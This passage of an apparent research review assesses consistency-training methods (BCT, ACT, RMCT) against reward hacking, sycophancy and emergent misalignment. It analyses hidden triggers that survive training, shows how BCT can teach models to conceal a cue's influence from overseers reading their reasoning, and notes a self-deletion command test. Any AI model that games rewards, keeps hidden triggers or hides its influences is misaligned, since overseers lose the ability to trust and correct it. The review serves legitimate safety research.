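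General safety seems to have declined slightly. On StrongREJECT, a test that scores how much help a model gives with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. (One passage in the paper's appendix treats the same rise as an improvement, but a higher score on this test means more harmful help.)

### BCT and ACT

Only BCT and ACT closely resemble a smoothness penalty, because they train the model to reduce the difference between its outputs or activations for two related prompts. The method that checks answer formats also compares prompts, but only to decide which replies to keep as training data. This table gives the results for BCT and ACT, and each figure is based on 20 runs.

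| Fault | BCT, runs with a fall | BCT, average change | ACT, runs with a fall | ACT, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 95% | −48.5 points | 100% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.5 points | 95% | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 70% | −13.2 points | 30% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 35% | +10.0 points | 10% | +18.8 points |

The sycophancy rate fell in 7 of 20 runs with BCT, which could be due to chance, but in only 2 of 20 with ACT, which is unlikely to be.

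The large falls may have happened because the models lost the ability to misbehave, along with many other abilities. The models averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, where guessing gives 25%. A model with so little ability left would struggle to exploit a coding test. Irpan and colleagues found little change in MMLU accuracy when they used both methods against sycophancy, so the methods do not always cause such damage. One possible cause is that Africa and Mani seem to have recomputed the clean targets from the model in training, so the targets could drift, whereas Irpan and colleagues took them from the initial model. The ability scores also need checking, because one table in Africa and Mani's paper implies an average MMLU score of 52% for the five other methods, and another implies about 33% for the same number of runs.

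A loss of ability could also have raised the measured sycophancy, because an automatic judge had to label every reply as either agreeing with the user or correcting the error, even if the reply was confused and did neither.

Africa and Mani suggest instead that their models were already sycophantic, so even the clean answers often contained the fault. That would be a clear case of agreement on the wrong thing, but it doesn't fit their example, where the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no user opinion to agree with.

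Ordinary chat training seems to give considerable protection. Under the five methods that train on new replies, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. This helps reconcile the results with the gains other researchers report, because they mostly started from chat models whose clean answers were good.

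Faults that researchers induce may also differ from those that arise naturally. Gemma 3 27B's distress-like replies after repeated rejection are a natural fault, which BCT helped with, while the activation methods did harm. Gautam and colleagues had edited BCT's clean targets for tone. In another test, they told the model that it could issue a command to delete itself. After training with any of the activation methods, it used the command at least as often as before.

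### Choosing replies or training on them

Several of the seven methods pick the highest-scoring of k replies, and Africa and Mani prove when this makes misbehaviour more common. Let η(s) be the probability that a reply with score s is bad. If η never falls as s rises, the highest-scoring of k replies is at least as likely to be bad as a single random reply, and raising k never lowers that probability. This is because the highest of k scores tends to be above a single random score, and replies with higher scores are at least as likely to be bad. If η never rises as s rises, the result reverses.

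For example, suppose 30% of a model's replies are sycophantic. If sycophantic replies always outscore honest ones, the highest-scoring of three replies is sycophantic whenever at least one of the three is, which has probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If they always score lower, all three must be sycophantic, and the probability is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the probability stays at 30%.

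In the experiments, η was usually close to flat, varying by less than 10 points between low and high scores. Having more replies to choose from didn't reliably help either. When the model scored its own replies, reward hacking fell by 22.0% with one reply per prompt and not at all with eight. (These seem to be relative changes, because a related test reports falls larger than the starting rate of 22.8%.)

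A simpler experiment suggests that much of the improvement comes from training on self-generated replies. Each model wrote one reply per prompt with deterministic decoding and then trained on those replies, without scoring or selecting them. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points. Three of the five more elaborate methods reduced reward hacking by less. Africa and Mani conclude that such training shifts the model's outputs enough to suppress brittle misbehaviour.

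Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a similar control for BCT in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B on its own clean answers, without adding the cue to the prompts, and this reduced how often the model followed the trained cue by two thirds as much as BCT did. The same control made Llama 3.1 8B follow cues more often, so self-training is not a dependable remedy.

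Sycophancy behaved differently, falling by 0.7 points on average with the simple baseline but rising by about 4 with the five other methods. Africa and Mani attribute the rise to the way those methods choose or revise replies, but the evidence for this is thinner. In the cases they plotted, η was also roughly flat for sycophancy, and by their theorem choosing between replies should then have little effect. The comparison is also confounded, because the baseline used deterministic decoding while most of the other methods sampled at random. When they compared matching runs, only one of the five methods raised sycophancy significantly more than the baseline did. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs when an independent reward model chose the replies, which gives their explanation some support, but the average rise was just 1.5 points.

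Their broader explanation is that sycophancy is stable and reward hacking is brittle. To test this, they compared the replies of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, the explanation depends on how consistently a single model behaves when its prompt changes, which a comparison between two models doesn't measure.

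Reward hacking also no longer looked brittle in larger models. In the two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, it rose by an average of 23.0 points and fell in none of the ten runs, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may cheat more coherently. They ran each combination of model and method only once, so the reversal is tentative, but it is a good reason to test a model at the size users will get rather than rely on results from a smaller one.

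### Behaviour behind a rare trigger

Some misbehaviour appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which an attacker may have planted or which may be a side effect of training. A paraphrase generator is unlikely to add that phrase, and a filter that checks meaning would probably reject the result. Suppose that one sampled paraphrase in a million contains it. A trainer who samples four paraphrases for each of 10,000 prompts then has about a 4% chance of ever including it. Even if the phrase completely reverses the model's behaviour, it adds at most 0.000001 to the expected average TV. The measured penalty can therefore be almost zero while the trigger still works. Training on other paraphrases might weaken the trigger, but only indirectly, through shared weights.

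If the trainer knows the trigger, BCT can use it as the cue. In a forum post, *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah tried this on triggers left behind by inoculation prompting, a safety method for training on data that contain bad behaviour without making the model behave badly in general. The trainer tells the model in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, that it has the bad trait. The model then associates the behaviour with that instruction and mostly behaves well without it. But restoring the instruction, or something like it, can bring the behaviour back.

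Gautam and Shah trained three open models on harmful advice about extreme sports, finance and medicine. The inoculation prompt for sports told the model that its advice often encouraged physical risk but that it was otherwise helpful and harmless. The models almost never gave misaligned replies to general questions without the prompt, but 28.9% to 40.4% of replies were misaligned when it was present, depending on the model. They then sampled about 200 replies without the prompt and trained each model, in a single pass, to give those replies with the prompt present. This reduced the misaligned share by 96% to 100%. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partly, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

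The effect carried over to related triggers. Gautam and Shah tried paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and indirect versions, such as asking the model to talk to a friend as an extreme-sports professional and skip the disclaimers. For the sports models, no paraphrased or indirect prompt averaged more than 3% misaligned replies. Excluding a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant, the highest rates were 2% for finance and 4% for medicine. The samples were small, with five replies to each of eight questions, according to Gautam and colleagues' paper on the same experiment. If none of 40 independent replies is misaligned, the true rate could still be about 7%.

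A commenter on the post asked whether the models might learn to ignore all system prompts, and a reply conceded that they might ignore instructions to give harmful advice. A comparison in the same discussion makes the worry more plausible. With the malicious-assistant prompt, the original models gave misaligned replies about 60% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the models trained with inoculation and then BCT. Few people would object to this change, and the inoculation training may have caused part of it, but it means the models had become less responsive to an instruction that BCT had not used as a cue. Gautam and Shah did not test whether the models still followed harmless system prompts.

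An overseer who suspects a hidden trigger but doesn't know the phrase can't build training pairs that include it. Success on paraphrases of a known trigger is also weak evidence that the penalty would work on an unrelated string of characters, which may share no meaning with anything in the training data.

### Hiding a cue's influence

BCT can also teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still affects its answer, because its targets are whole replies to clean prompts and so never refer to the cue. Suppose that, when the cue is present, a model mentions it in 60% of replies and gives the target's final answer with probability 0.5, compared with 0.9 when the cue is absent. Never mentioning the cue would lower the loss by log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, but ignoring the cue when answering would lower it by only log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. Losing these mentions is a problem for overseers who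 read a model's written reasoning to find out what influenced it, for example whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on questions that came with an argument for a wrong option. They tested the models on very hard exam questions with that cue and five others, such as worked examples with wrong answers. They measured the share of replies that referred to the cue in any way, counting only questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the suggested option. BCT substantially reduced this share in both models, both for the trained cue and for the average of the others. A control that trained on two copies of the clean prompt left the share nearly unchanged.

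Their remedy, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. For each question it samples 128 replies with the cue and 128 without. Let p be the share with the cue that gives the suggested answer, and p_ref the share without it. Each reply to the prompt with the cue then earns the reward

−(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the reply gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.40 and p_ref = 0.05, a reply that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14. Mentioning the cue makes no difference to the reward. Like AIR, RMCT compares only one average and lets the rest of the reply vary.

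BCT worked better than RMCT on the trained cue. On the five new cues, the two methods reduced switching about equally in Llama, but only RMCT reduced it significantly in gpt-oss. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue in either model, although it reduced mentions of the trained cue in gpt-oss. That reduction may have occurred because replies that mention a cue are more likely to follow it, so a reward that discourages following can also discourage mentioning.

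Some of the switched answers must be due to chance, because Imran and colleagues sampled only one reply with the cue and one without. This could make BCT look worse than it is. Suppose 30 answers switch before training, 5 of them by chance, and the model mentions the cue in the other 25, or 83%. If training leaves 10 switches, 5 of them by chance, the share falls to 50% even though the model conceals nothing. But chance switching doesn't explain the difference between the methods. In Llama, both reduced switching on new cues by about the same amount, but only BCT substantially reduced mentions. In gpt-oss, BCT reduced mentions of new cues without significantly reducing switching. The case for concealment is therefore fairly good, at least for these two models and for multiple-choice questions.

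The count of mentions includes indirect references that a monitor might miss, so it probably overstates how easily an overseer could detect the influence. RMCT also takes more computation than BCT. It used only 64 training questions but sampled 16,384 replies, four times the number of examples in BCT's training data.

### When the cue is right

Earlier sycophancy tests of these methods used only wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues tested BCT, ACT, attention matching and RMCT with both right and wrong cues, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took questions that the models answered wrongly without help and added a cue pointing to either the right option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of the questions. After training, they followed both kinds far less often, and the two decreases differed by at most 7 points for every method. In the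 training data, 80% of the cues were wrong.

They also tried to make BCT more selective by adjusting its targets based on whether the cue was correct. This mostly weakened BCT's effect on both correct and incorrect cues.

In training, the cue always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues, and BCT made Llama follow them more often. RMCT's effect depended less on the cue's position in Llama. The same seemed true in Gemma, but mainly because the model had come to favour D, which it chose on 54% of questions without a cue, and so appeared to resist cues suggesting any other letter.

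Training had weakened the cue's influence without removing the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues already knew of a few attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting those heads to their values for the prompt without the cue corrected between 60% and 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Brief, harmless fine-tuning also brought back some cue following, but it made the original models more susceptible too, so consistency training may not be unusually fragile.

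These findings reduce the value of the reported safety gains more for some cues than for others. The wording that disguises a harmful request is never a good reason to grant it, so ignoring that wording does little harm, provided the model doesn't start refusing harmless requests. A user's opinion is sometimes right, so part of the measured gain against sycophancy may be offset by the model ignoring useful corrections. Gupta and colleagues point to a reinforcement learning method that uses cues that are right half the time and rewards correct answers whether the cue is right or wrong. Models trained that way still did well when the cue was right. Unlike BCT and ACT, the method requires known correct answers.
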